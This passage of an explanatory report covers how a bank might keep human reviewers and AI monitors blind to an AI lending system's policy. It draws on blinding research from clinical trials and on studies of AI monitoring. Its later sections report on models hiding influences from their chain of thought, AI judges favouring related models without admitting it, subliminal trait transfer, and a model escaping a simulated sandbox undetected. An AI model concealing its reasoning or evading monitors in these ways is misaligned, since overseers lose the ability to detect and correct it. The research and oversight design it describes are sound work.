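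where *c* and *w* are the shares of correct and wrong guesses and *n* is the number of answers. Here the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.78, so these 11 answers are compatible with perfect blinding and also with a serious leak.

In the control group, one patient guessed right, six thought they had received the new treatment and four didn't know, which gives an index of −0.45. Patients in both groups tended to believe they had the new treatment. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, argue that Bang's index misleads in such cases because it assumes that people with no information will split their guesses evenly. They prefer to subtract the share of control patients who guess "treatment" from the share of treated patients who do.

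The table shows this difference, Bang's index and an older index by Kenneth James and colleagues for three sets of answers. James's index is 0 if everyone guesses right, about 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". The second row comes from a real acupuncture trial, and the other two are invented. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) calculated all the values in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*.

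| Treated group: treatment / dummy / don't know | Control group: treatment / dummy / don't know | Bang's index for each group | James's index | Difference between groups, ignoring "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 42 / 0 / 0 | 19 / 2 / 0 | 1 and −0.81 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 15 / 0 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 85 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 |

In the acupuncture trial, all the treated patients and 19 of the 21 control patients thought they had received real acupuncture. A patient's guess was therefore a poor guide to which treatment they had received, even though Bang's index for the treated group alone suggests that blinding failed completely.

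The last row matters more for a bank. Clinical trial researchers often accept any Bang index between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding. A group in which 15 people know the answer and 85 have no idea scores 0.15, so it passes. Those 15 could be the reviewers who have worked out the lending rule. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate and its interval instead of relying on a cutoff.

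"Don't know" is also an unreliable answer. In a heart trial that Petroff and colleagues were running, 29% of patients at one site chose it, compared with 72% at another. They think the difference came from how staff and patients talked to each other, and they recommend making everyone pick a group.

### When people guess right because the treatment works

In all of these tests, correct guesses may show only that the treatment works, since a patient whose pain disappears will sensibly guess that they got the real treatment.

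One answer is to ask for guesses early, after a leak could have happened but before the treatment has had time to work. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether timing matters. Endometrial scratching uses a thin tube to take a sample from the lining of the womb, and the trials examined whether it helped couples conceive. Women in the control group had a sham procedure in which the tube never entered the womb. The researchers randomly assigned 278 women to guess which procedure they had received, either soon afterward or about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant.

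Across both groups, 161 women guessed right, 58 guessed wrong and 59 didn't know. These counts come from the paper's table because the percentages in its summary add up to 109%. Bang's index was 0.51 in the scratching group and 0.23 in the sham group. Early guesses in the scratching group were, if anything, more accurate than late ones, with indices of 0.60 and 0.41. A successful treatment can't explain this, because scratching had no detectable effect on pregnancy.

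Trialists can also ask people why they guessed what they did. In the scratching trial, the main clue was pain. Women rated their pain 4.5 out of 10 on average after scratching and 1.4 after the sham. Of those who correctly guessed scratching and gave a reason, 64% cited pain.

The late guesses still show why the objection is reasonable. All nine women who conceived after scratching guessed that they had been scratched, but so did five of the eight who conceived after the sham. Many of them apparently took their pregnancy as evidence that they had been scratched, although scratching had made no detectable difference.

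Arandjelović (2015), in *Clinical Trial Adaptation by Matching Evidence in Complementary Patient Sub-groups*, uses a different method, comparing only patients who hold the same belief about which treatment they received. For example, it compares treated patients who think they got the placebo with control patients who think so too. This should remove the effect of the belief itself, but it can also hide a real benefit. If patients guess their treatment from how much they have improved, those with the same belief will have improved by similar amounts, whether or not they were treated.

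At the bank, the equivalent objection is that a reviewer may predict the system's outputs because both are good at judging loans. Choosing the right test cases helps with this problem, but asking early doesn't.

### How often trials check, and whether failure matters

Most trials don't test their blinding. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites a review by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials, or 2%, reported a test. Many trials don't make clear who was blind. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, only 14% of 622 anesthesiology trials explicitly stated whether participants, care providers and data collectors were each blinded. With so few tests, it is hard to say how often blinding fails, especially since the researchers who test it and publish the result may not be typical.

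When blinding fails, the results may not change. In the scratching trials, 89% of women in each group reported well-timed intercourse over the study period, and the groups had almost the same number of protocol violations (24 and 23). Much of this was self-reported, so some changes in behavior may have gone unnoticed. Lensen and colleagues explain that the CONSORT guidelines dropped their recommendation to report blinding tests because the effect on behavior matters more than the guesses.

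Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies that compared results with and without blinding. They found that a lack of blinding may make treatments look somewhat better than they are, though most of the evidence was of low certainty. The evidence was strongest for the people who assess patients' outcomes, whose job is the closest to an overseer's. Within the same trials, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.86 times the odds ratio from blinded ones. So if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded assessors would find a cut of about 31%.

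These studies compared trials with and without blinding, so they don't show what happens when blinding fails a test. Pitre and colleagues point out that blinding had probably failed in some of the blinded trials, which would make the measured difference too small.

### When the content gives away its source

An overseer can also be unblinded by material that reveals its source, as happens in peer review. In 2018 Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported on three computer science conferences that hid authors' names from reviewers and asked the reviewers to guess them. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic were more likely to guess, but no more likely to be right. Hiding the names therefore worked for most reviews, although a reviewer who didn't guess may still have had a suspicion.

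AI systems can have recognizable habits too. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems without being told which system wrote which answer. The researchers displayed all answers in the same format but worried that physicians might recognize a vendor from the sources it cited, so they based their main analysis on physicians who saw no citations. The same system came out ahead with and without citations, which is reassuring, but other clues remained. One system's answer, for example, was the shorter of the two in 83% of its comparisons. Asking physicians to name the vendor after each comparison would directly test whether they could recognize it.

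Removing a name may achieve little if the rest of the text implies it. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) tested how much AI models that predict clinical trial results rely on knowing the treatment. Koyun cut every mention of the treatment from the trial descriptions given to the models. A language model shown only these blinded descriptions still named the right class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, and the exact drug 21% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The patients' condition, the entry criteria and the outcome the trial measured were enough to narrow down the treatment. The same model scored the guesses, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap from chance is too large to dismiss.

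Koyun estimated chance accuracy by scoring each guess against the treatment from a different, randomly chosen trial. This gives the right baseline even when some answers are much more common than others. A bank could test its screens before any reviewer sees them by asking a language model to guess the hidden output from everything else on display and comparing its accuracy with this baseline.

Listing likely leaks in advance also helps. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) replaced gene names with codes before asking a language model to rank drug targets, but warns that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies the gene KRAS. Cuccarese advises analysts to look for such giveaways and rescale them, group them into ranges or drop them. At the bank, a giveaway might be a "priority" flag that appears only on applications the system has declined.

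Reviewers sometimes cannot tell whether an output came from an AI or a person. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three senior radiologists review 1,519 readings of newborns' brain scans and guess whether each came from an AI system or a junior radiologist. The seniors were right 407 times, wrong 378 times and unsure 734 times.

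The paper's index for each group doesn't match these counts. The index of 0.007 for the AI's 757 readings implies about 5 more right guesses than wrong, and the index of −0.031 for the juniors' 762 readings implies about 24 more wrong than right. Together they imply about 18 more wrong guesses than right, but the counts show 29 more right than wrong. If the second index were +0.031, the two groups would add up to 29, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. Either way, the pooled index is 29/1,519 = 0.019, with an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.06, so the seniors as a group could hardly tell the AI's readings from the juniors'. With only three seniors, one could still have been better at it than the pooled figure suggests.

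In a similar trial in the United States, cardiologists did slightly better than chance at guessing whether an initial reading came from an AI or a sonographer. When they committed to a guess, they were right 57% of the time. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated blinding indices of 0.07 for the AI's readings and 0.09 for the sonographers'. They call this random guessing because both indices are below 0.2, though the intervals around both lie entirely above zero. The cardiologists probably couldn't tell the sources apart well enough for it to affect many of their decisions.

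### Testing whether a reviewer can predict the system

A reviewer at the bank already knows that the outputs come from the system. The bank needs to test whether the reviewer knows how the system decides, so it should ask the reviewer to guess the system's outputs.

The bank picks 40 old applications that the reviewer hasn't seen. The system got 20 right and 20 wrong, approving ten and declining ten in each group. The reviewer predicts the system's output on all 40. As in the research on forward simulation, this balance keeps good judgment about loans from raising the score above the 20 expected from guessing.

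To find the system's errors, the bank needs to know the right answers. Repayment records provide them for approved loans. For declined applications, the bank needs a panel of experienced lenders to judge each file without seeing the system's output.

The reviewer must make a prediction for every case, with no "don't know" option, and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. The confidence ratings can show, for example, that a reviewer is certain about a third of the cases and guessing on the rest.

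Someone who guesses at random gets 26 or more right with a probability of about 0.04:

P(26 or more) = [C(40, 26) + C(40, 27) + … + C(40, 40)]/2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.040,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 40. A score of 26 is therefore reasonable evidence that the reviewer has learned something. On Bang's scale it is (26 − 14)/40 = 0.30.

A lower score is weaker evidence of blindness. A reviewer who can predict 70% of outputs on such a test will reach 26 about 81% of the time, but one who can predict 60% will reach it only 32% of the time. Detecting slight knowledge would require adding cases to the bank or pooling the scores of several reviewers.

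Random guessing may also be the wrong baseline, because lenders who have never seen the system's outputs can share some of its mistakes. The bank should therefore give the same 40 cases to a group of these lenders and compare their scores with the reviewers', much as Petroff and colleagues compare treated and control patients. If the unexposed group averages 22 correct (55%), a reviewer needs 28 correct for about the same level of evidence (*p* ≈ 0.04).

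Reviewers should not learn how they did on individual cases, because that would reveal forty outputs, more than the exposure budget of 30 worked out earlier. A reviewer who expects a prediction test every month may also start looking for patterns. Lensen and colleagues mention a similar concern about trials, that repeated questions encourage participants to try to work out their treatment. Testing every three months seems a sensible compromise, though no direct evidence supports any particular interval.

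Repeated tests also produce false alarms. If the bank tests six reviewers four times a year, it runs 24 tests. Even if everyone is guessing, the chance that at least one score reaches 26 is 1 − 0.96²⁴, or about 63%. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the yearly risk of any false alarm below 5%, the risk on each test can be at most 0.05/24, or about 0.002, which raises the threshold to 30 correct answers. But a reviewer who can predict 70% of outputs would reach 30 only about 31% of the time.

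A better plan is to retest anyone who scores 26 or more, using 40 fresh cases, and act only if they reach 26 again. Someone who is guessing reaches 26 both times with a probability of about 0.0016, so the chance of a false alarm across all 24 tests is about 4% a year. A reviewer who can predict 70% of outputs is caught about 65% of the time, twice as often as with the stricter cutoff.

### Testing whether a reviewer has taken on the system's errors

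The prediction test can't show whether a reviewer's own judgment has changed. To detect bias inheritance, the bank has to watch the reviewer's decisions on cases where the system's policy leads to the wrong answer.

The bank can test whether the blinding held by planting old applications, with new names and dates, among the reviewer's ordinary work. The auditor chooses cases that show the system's systematic errors, such as declining good applicants because their income is irregular, since one-off errors have no pattern for a reviewer to absorb. The reviewer judges these cases without seeing the system's output or knowing which cases are planted, and the bank records how often the reviewer makes the same mistake as the system. Planting should start before the reviewer has seen any outputs, to give a baseline.

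A rise in errors could also mean that the reviewer is tired or overworked. The bank should therefore plant a second set of cases that the system gets right but that unexposed lenders find equally hard. Suppose a reviewer's error rate goes from 10% to 25% on the first set and from 10% to 12% on the second. The extra rise of 13 percentage points follows the system's pattern. Unexposed lenders should judge the same cases at the same times, in case a change in the economy or in the bank's guidelines has affected everyone.

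A few applications with no clear right answer are worth adding, because participants in the tissue experiments also shifted toward the AI's leaning when they judged evenly split samples. A reviewer who starts declining more of these applications than unexposed lenders do may be drifting toward the system's policy.

The main difficulty is the small number of test cases per reviewer. If the bank plants five cases a month from the first set, each reviewer sees 60 in a year. Suppose a reviewer gets 3 of the first 30 wrong and 9 of the next 30. The error rate has tripled, but if those 12 errors had fallen at random across the year, nine or more would land in the second half about 5% of the time, so a full year of testing has produced only borderline evidence. Pooling all six reviewers shows much sooner whether the bank's arrangements are working, but is less informative about any one reviewer.

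Lin and colleagues also looked at 17 cases in which junior radiologists had been right on their own and the AI was wrong. The juniors changed none of their answers after seeing the AI's. That is encouraging, but 17 cases are too few to show that such changes are rare. Even if juniors switched to the AI's wrong answer 16% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no switches in 17 cases, assuming the cases were independent.

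### When the two tests disagree

The tests measure different things, so a reviewer can fail either one alone. The table gives a reasonable response to each combination.

| Can the reviewer predict the system? | Have their errors moved toward the system's? | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of it | No sign of it | Continue, and test again on schedule |
| Yes | No sign of it | Stop showing them outputs, plant more cases, and consider making them an auditor |
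| No sign of it | Yes | Take them off the affected kinds of application, have an unexposed lender recheck recent decisions, and retrain them on loans with known outcomes |
| Yes | Yes | Move them off this system, recheck their decisions since the last clean test, and find out how they learned the policy |

A reviewer who can predict the system's decisions but hasn't adopted its policy may still be good at catching its errors. The bank can no longer treat that reviewer as blind, though, and the reviewer's agreement with the system is harder to interpret.

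The opposite result, in which a reviewer picks up the system's errors but still can't predict its decisions well, is easier to miss. Suppose a reviewer has no idea how the system decides, so they predict that it will agree with them. The system got 20 of the 40 test cases right, and the reviewer judges 19 of those correctly. On the 20 it got wrong, they used to make the same mistake in 2 cases, but after a year of exposure they make it in 6. Their prediction score rises only from 21 to 25, which is still below the threshold of 26. A bank that used only the prediction test would conclude that this reviewer was still blind, even though they now miss three times as many of the system's errors.

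If the bank can run only one test, it should plant cases. Planted cases measure whether the reviewer still catches the system's errors, which is the reviewer's job. The prediction test is quicker, taking one sitting instead of several months, and it can show that the reviewer is able to guess outputs the bank has hidden.

When a reviewer's errors have moved toward the system's, removing the reviewer fixes only future decisions. The bank also has to recheck the applications where the reviewer and the system agreed, because nobody else has looked at them. It should start with applications that resemble the planted cases the reviewer got wrong.

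## Separating an AI monitor from the system it checks

The bank could also give some of the checking to a monitor (an AI overseer). A monitor is easier to blind than a person in one respect. A language model retains nothing from earlier cases unless someone trains it on them or includes them in its *context*, the text it receives with each request. The bank can therefore start the monitor afresh on every application, which it can't do with human reviewers, even by rotating them.

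In another respect, a monitor is harder to blind, because it can share the lending system's errors before seeing any of its outputs. This can happen when the two come from the same developer, were trained on the same data, or even use the same weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

The effect of exposure is easy to measure because the monitor can start each judgment with an empty context. The bank can have it judge 500 old applications this way, then again with 50 of the system's earlier decisions placed above each one. If the monitor repeats more of the system's errors in the second run, the earlier decisions are the likely cause. Repeating the first run shows how much the verdicts vary by chance. The bank can't test people this way, because they can't judge an application again as if they had never seen the decisions.

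However, a monitor with no memory can't detect patterns across cases. That remains the job of the auditor, or of a second monitor that sees many outputs together but doesn't judge individual applications.

### Earlier verdicts in the monitor's context

A monitor's context can easily contain more than the bank intended. A resubmitted application may still have the first verdict attached, or the software may run a batch of applications through one conversation.

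Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier score affects a language model's grading. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading guide. In the second, it also stated that the text was a revision. The third added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4. The score therefore contained no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

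The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's *d* is the shift in score divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Model | Change in average score | Cohen's *d* | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
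| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

The fall in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. It was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points on average) than for the other three kinds of text (0.28 to 0.34 points). Since every earlier score was below the pass mark, the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise grades. It also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, because the two always appeared together.

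It is unclear whether a more extreme earlier score has a larger effect. On one piece of creative writing, the probability that GPT-4.1's grade would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to nearly 100% when an earlier score appeared, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response. But they chose that text because the effect was strong there, and in a second test of the same model, on a summary, each extra point on the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27 points. On a straight-line fit, an earlier score of 1.0 would lower the grade by about 0.8 points and one of 3.9 by 0.05.

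Another test is closer to the bank's situation. A company had used an older AI model to sort messages into three compliance categories, and people had then established the right answers. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that the older model had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and about half as many, 11.3%, when it could. The researchers also attached a random wrong label to 219 messages that the older model had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these was 76.3% without the label and 68.5% with it, and it adopted the wrong label for 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without one.

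Telling the model to disregard the earlier verdict removed the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. Even with this warning, though, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the 222 errors when the old label was visible (22.5% versus 29.7%), and the warning didn't reduce the overall shift in the grading test. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that shift larger. With an AI monitor, unlike a person, the bank doesn't have to rely on warnings, because its software can delete the old verdict from the context.

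Earlier verdicts on the same case can influence a monitor, and so can earlier cases. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), models answered hard multiple-choice questions after reading worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, and this pattern steered their answers. A monitor that reviews applications in one long conversation, with the system's decision beside each, could pick up the lending policy in the same way.

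### Training the monitor on the system's outputs

Starting a monitor with an empty context doesn't keep it blind to the system's policy if that policy is already in its weights. A bank that wants to adapt a general model to monitor lending needs thousands of labeled applications, and the cheapest source is its own archive. If the system made the decisions in that archive, training on them teaches the monitor the system's policy, including its errors.

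The bank might try to prevent this by training the monitor only on material that seems unrelated to the policy, such as the system's letters to customers. An experiment reported by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggests this is less safe than it sounds. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the resulting data, which never mentioned cats, and afterwards the student sometimes named cats as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*.

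Their explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In a simplified version, giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

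Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input at all therefore moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at worst sideways, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* differs from the teacher's and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues mostly found no transfer between models that had started from different weights.

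Later work has confirmed the effect but made its cause less clear. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that it depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that one model, Ministral, didn't show it at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced it by training all of a model's weights.

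Tang and colleagues also found that a student can pick up the teacher's preference without a shared start, but this happens much less often and the effect is much smaller. They counted the runs in which a student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a comparison group. When teacher and student began as the same small model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. Between two different model designs, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

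Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A filter that inspects records one at a time for suspicious content would miss this difference, because it appears only in totals across many records.

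Ordinary prose can also pass on a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text, after aggressive filtering. Two of the five traits transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that natural language can pass a trait between models with different designs, which number sequences have mostly failed to do, so letters to customers are probably a riskier training set than lists of numbers.

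These experiments dealt mainly with simple preferences, such as a favorite animal. None measured whether a monitor trained on a lending system's letters catches fewer of that system's errors, so the risk to the bank is plausible but unproven. In its own training, the bank can easily avoid the risk by keeping everything the system has written out of the monitor's data and getting labels from people who judged the applications without seeing that text. But it can't check what a developer trained the monitor on beforehand, and developers often train new models on text from older ones.

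### When the monitor and the system are related

A monitor can also acquire the policy by sharing the system's origins. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture tend to make the same mistakes. Such a monitor might also judge the system too leniently because it favors models related to it.

Comparing scores can't show whether a model favors the work of related models, because that work may deserve high marks. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking AI coding agents to grade answers that one model had written but that were labeled as the work of different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, gave higher scores to answers credited to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus than to answers credited to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Codex, OpenAI's agent, did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Both agents also favored answers credited to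 more capable models, and they usually gave no indication that the labels had affected their grades.

Other results in the same paper are less consistent. When asked how likely the AI boom was to collapse, Claude models gave a lower probability to a user considering an investment in Anthropic than to one considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such leaning, and one Gemini model leaned slightly against Google, its developer. Telling the graders to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Betley and colleagues say many of the biases were small, and that they developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results shouldn't be used to rank developers. Family favoritism exists but varies among AI judges, so a bank would have to test for it in the particular monitor it plans to use.

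Because the graders were responding to labels, the bank can remove much of the risk by deleting the names of the system and its developer from everything the monitor reads. A monitor might still recognize the writing style of a related model, which is a reason to have it judge the decision alone before it reads any of the system's prose.

The bank shouldn't rely on the monitor's own explanations to show whether a label influenced it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two answers, each with an invented label, and then swapped the labels. When the labels dated the answers to 1950 and 2025, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. Two other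 models often mentioned them on the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points. These are older models and each test used only 100 pairs of answers, but the bank can easily run the same check by swapping the labels on its own cases and counting how many verdicts change.

One good reason to give a monitor the same weights as the system is that it can then read the system's internal activity as well as its text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Their monitors were small additions to the watched model, trained to tell whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed its answer. They were scored on the chance that a monitor ranks a random changed answer above a random unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors with access to the original computations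 scored between 0.96 and 0.98, and monitors that only processed a reformatted copy of the conversation scored at most 0.014 less.

The original computations helped more when rewording the question changed the model's behavior. But all of these monitors, including those that read copies, used the watched model's weights, so we can't tell from the experiment how well a monitor from another model family would have done. The small gain is a weak reason for a bank to accept the errors that a monitor shares with the model it watches when both use the same weights.

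### Should a monitor see the reasoning?

The main argument for withholding the system's reasoning from human overseers was that a persuasive rationale makes them less willing to object. Such a rationale might sway an AI monitor too. But reading the reasoning is also one of the best ways found so far for a monitor to catch a system misbehaving.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared OpenAI monitors that read the chain of thought with monitors that saw only a model's actions. The monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. This makes sense because different causes can lead to the same action. If the lending system declines an applicant after reading another customer's file, the decision looks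 ordinary, but the reasoning may contain the other customer's name.

The bank can make this comparison on its own system. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an AI agent a hidden side task and calculated the "percent uncaught", the share of completed side tasks that the monitor failed to flag. Some monitors could see the agent's reasoning and others could not. The bank could calculate the same percentage for its monitor, using the planted errors suggested earlier for testing reviewers with and without the reasoning.

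Visible reasoning can also make a monitor less effective. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A monitor that finds a sensible explanation may stop examining the decision itself.

### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

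A model's reasoning is useful for detecting faults but unreliable for ruling them out. Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave seven reasoning models a task and added an irrelevant detail that tended to change the answer. For instance, a user choosing between flights might mention that one airline had been criticized over its labor practices. In one version the detail appeared in passing, and in the other the prompt told the model to act on it and hide that it had done so. A monitor then read the reasoning and decided whether the detail had influenced the answer.

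When the model had instructions to hide the influence, the monitor caught 60% to 94% of the changed answers, because the instructions tended to appear in the model's reasoning. When the detail was mentioned in passing, the detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third and about the same in the fourth. These conditions favored the monitor because it had a specific detail to look for, while a bank's monitor would have to consider everything in the file.

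When the researchers told the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, the monitor's detection rate in the flight-style tasks fell from 16% to 5%, but the irrelevant detail still changed the models' choices. A bank that tells its lending system to ignore nationality could similarly end up with decisions that still depend on nationality, even though the system's reasoning never mentions it.

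Detection improved when the model had to reason before a detail could influence it. The researchers split the detail into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, which the model had to connect before it knew which option to avoid. The monitor then caught 51% of the changed answers, compared with 12% when the same sort of fact appeared in one piece. A model's reasoning seems to reveal the most when the model can't reach its decision without it, whereas a model can decline someone because of a postal code without such reasoning.

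Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, found that the source of information also affects how often a model's reasoning discloses its use. They gave 15 models hints about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the hint came from a document retrieved by a software tool than when it was in the user's message. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary spelled it out.

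The researchers' measure of silent influence is

*U* = *C*(1 − *V*),

where *C* is the share of answers that follow the hint and *V* is the share of those answers whose reasoning admits it. If half of the answers follow the hint and the reasoning admits this for 40% of them, *U* is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers.

Gema and colleagues also tested two monitors with and without the reasoning. The reasoning detectably helped the newer one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the hint was in the user's message. It helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini whether the hint was there or elsewhere. A lending system gets most of its information from retrieved payslips, account records and emails rather than from user messages, so its reasoning may be least informative about the material the bank cares about.

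A short calculation shows how little innocent-looking reasoning proves. Suppose a forbidden detail influences 10% of the system's decisions, and that the reasoning reveals this in 16% of those cases and never gives a false sign of it. After reading reasoning with no sign of the detail, a monitor should put the chance of influence at

(0.10 × 0.84)/(0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90) ≈ 8.5%.

The clean reasoning lowered the figure by only one and a half points. If the reasoning revealed the influence in 90% of cases, the figure would fall to about 1%. A monitor should therefore treat a mention of the influence in the reasoning as strong evidence that it was present, and the lack of a mention as weak evidence that it was absent, unless the bank has measured how often its own system reveals such influences.

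Translating a model's internal activity into English has so far worked badly as a way around the problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied a method that writes a short explanation of a model's internal state at one moment. Monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation from among several subtly false ones. A score of 0% means the evidence didn't help, and 100% means perfect ranking. A language model acting as the monitor scored 12% for one watched model and about 25% for the other when it read the explanations, and between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation itself.

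The explanations also never mentioned a hint in the prompt when it had caused the model's answer, although a simple classifier could detect the hint's effect in the same internal activity. If a bank wants to inspect the system's internal activity, a classifier trained to detect one specific fault is probably a better choice than a general explanation in prose.

### How the value of reasoning is changing

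Earlier results gave some reason to trust a model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in it, and that they got worse with more late-stage training and more time to reason. A model that can't control its chain of thought will have difficulty hiding things from a monitor that reads it.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

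Models now need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Deciding a loan application probably takes much less reasoning, so a current model may not need to write anything revealing to do it.

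Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

Hiding the reasoning isn't a safe alternative, because monitors that see only actions are also becoming less effective. In one test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can do) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one without its usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly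 all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

An AI system escaping a sandbox is very different from one misjudging loans, and an action-only monitor at the bank has an easier task because it can judge each application for itself. But the results do affect whether the bank should hide the AI's reasoning from its monitors. Hiding it from every monitor would give up evidence that still helps catch some faults, though the reasoning may be less informative in newer models. When the lending system moves to a new model, the bank should repeat its tests instead of assuming that the old detection rate holds.

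### Judging the output and the reasoning in separate stages

The bank can run two monitors and show the system's reasoning to only one of them. The first monitor judges each application from the file and the bank's lending standards, without seeing the system's reasoning and preferably without seeing its output. Software then compares this monitor's verdict with the system's and flags any disagreement. The second monitor reads the file, the output and the reasoning, and looks for specific faults such as a misread payslip, a decision based on a forbidden ground or a claim that the file contradicts.

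A single human reviewer has to follow these steps in order, because a person can't forget the reasoning after reading it. Two monitors with separate contexts can work at the same time, as long as the first never receives the reasoning and the second never receives the first one's verdict, which could anchor it.

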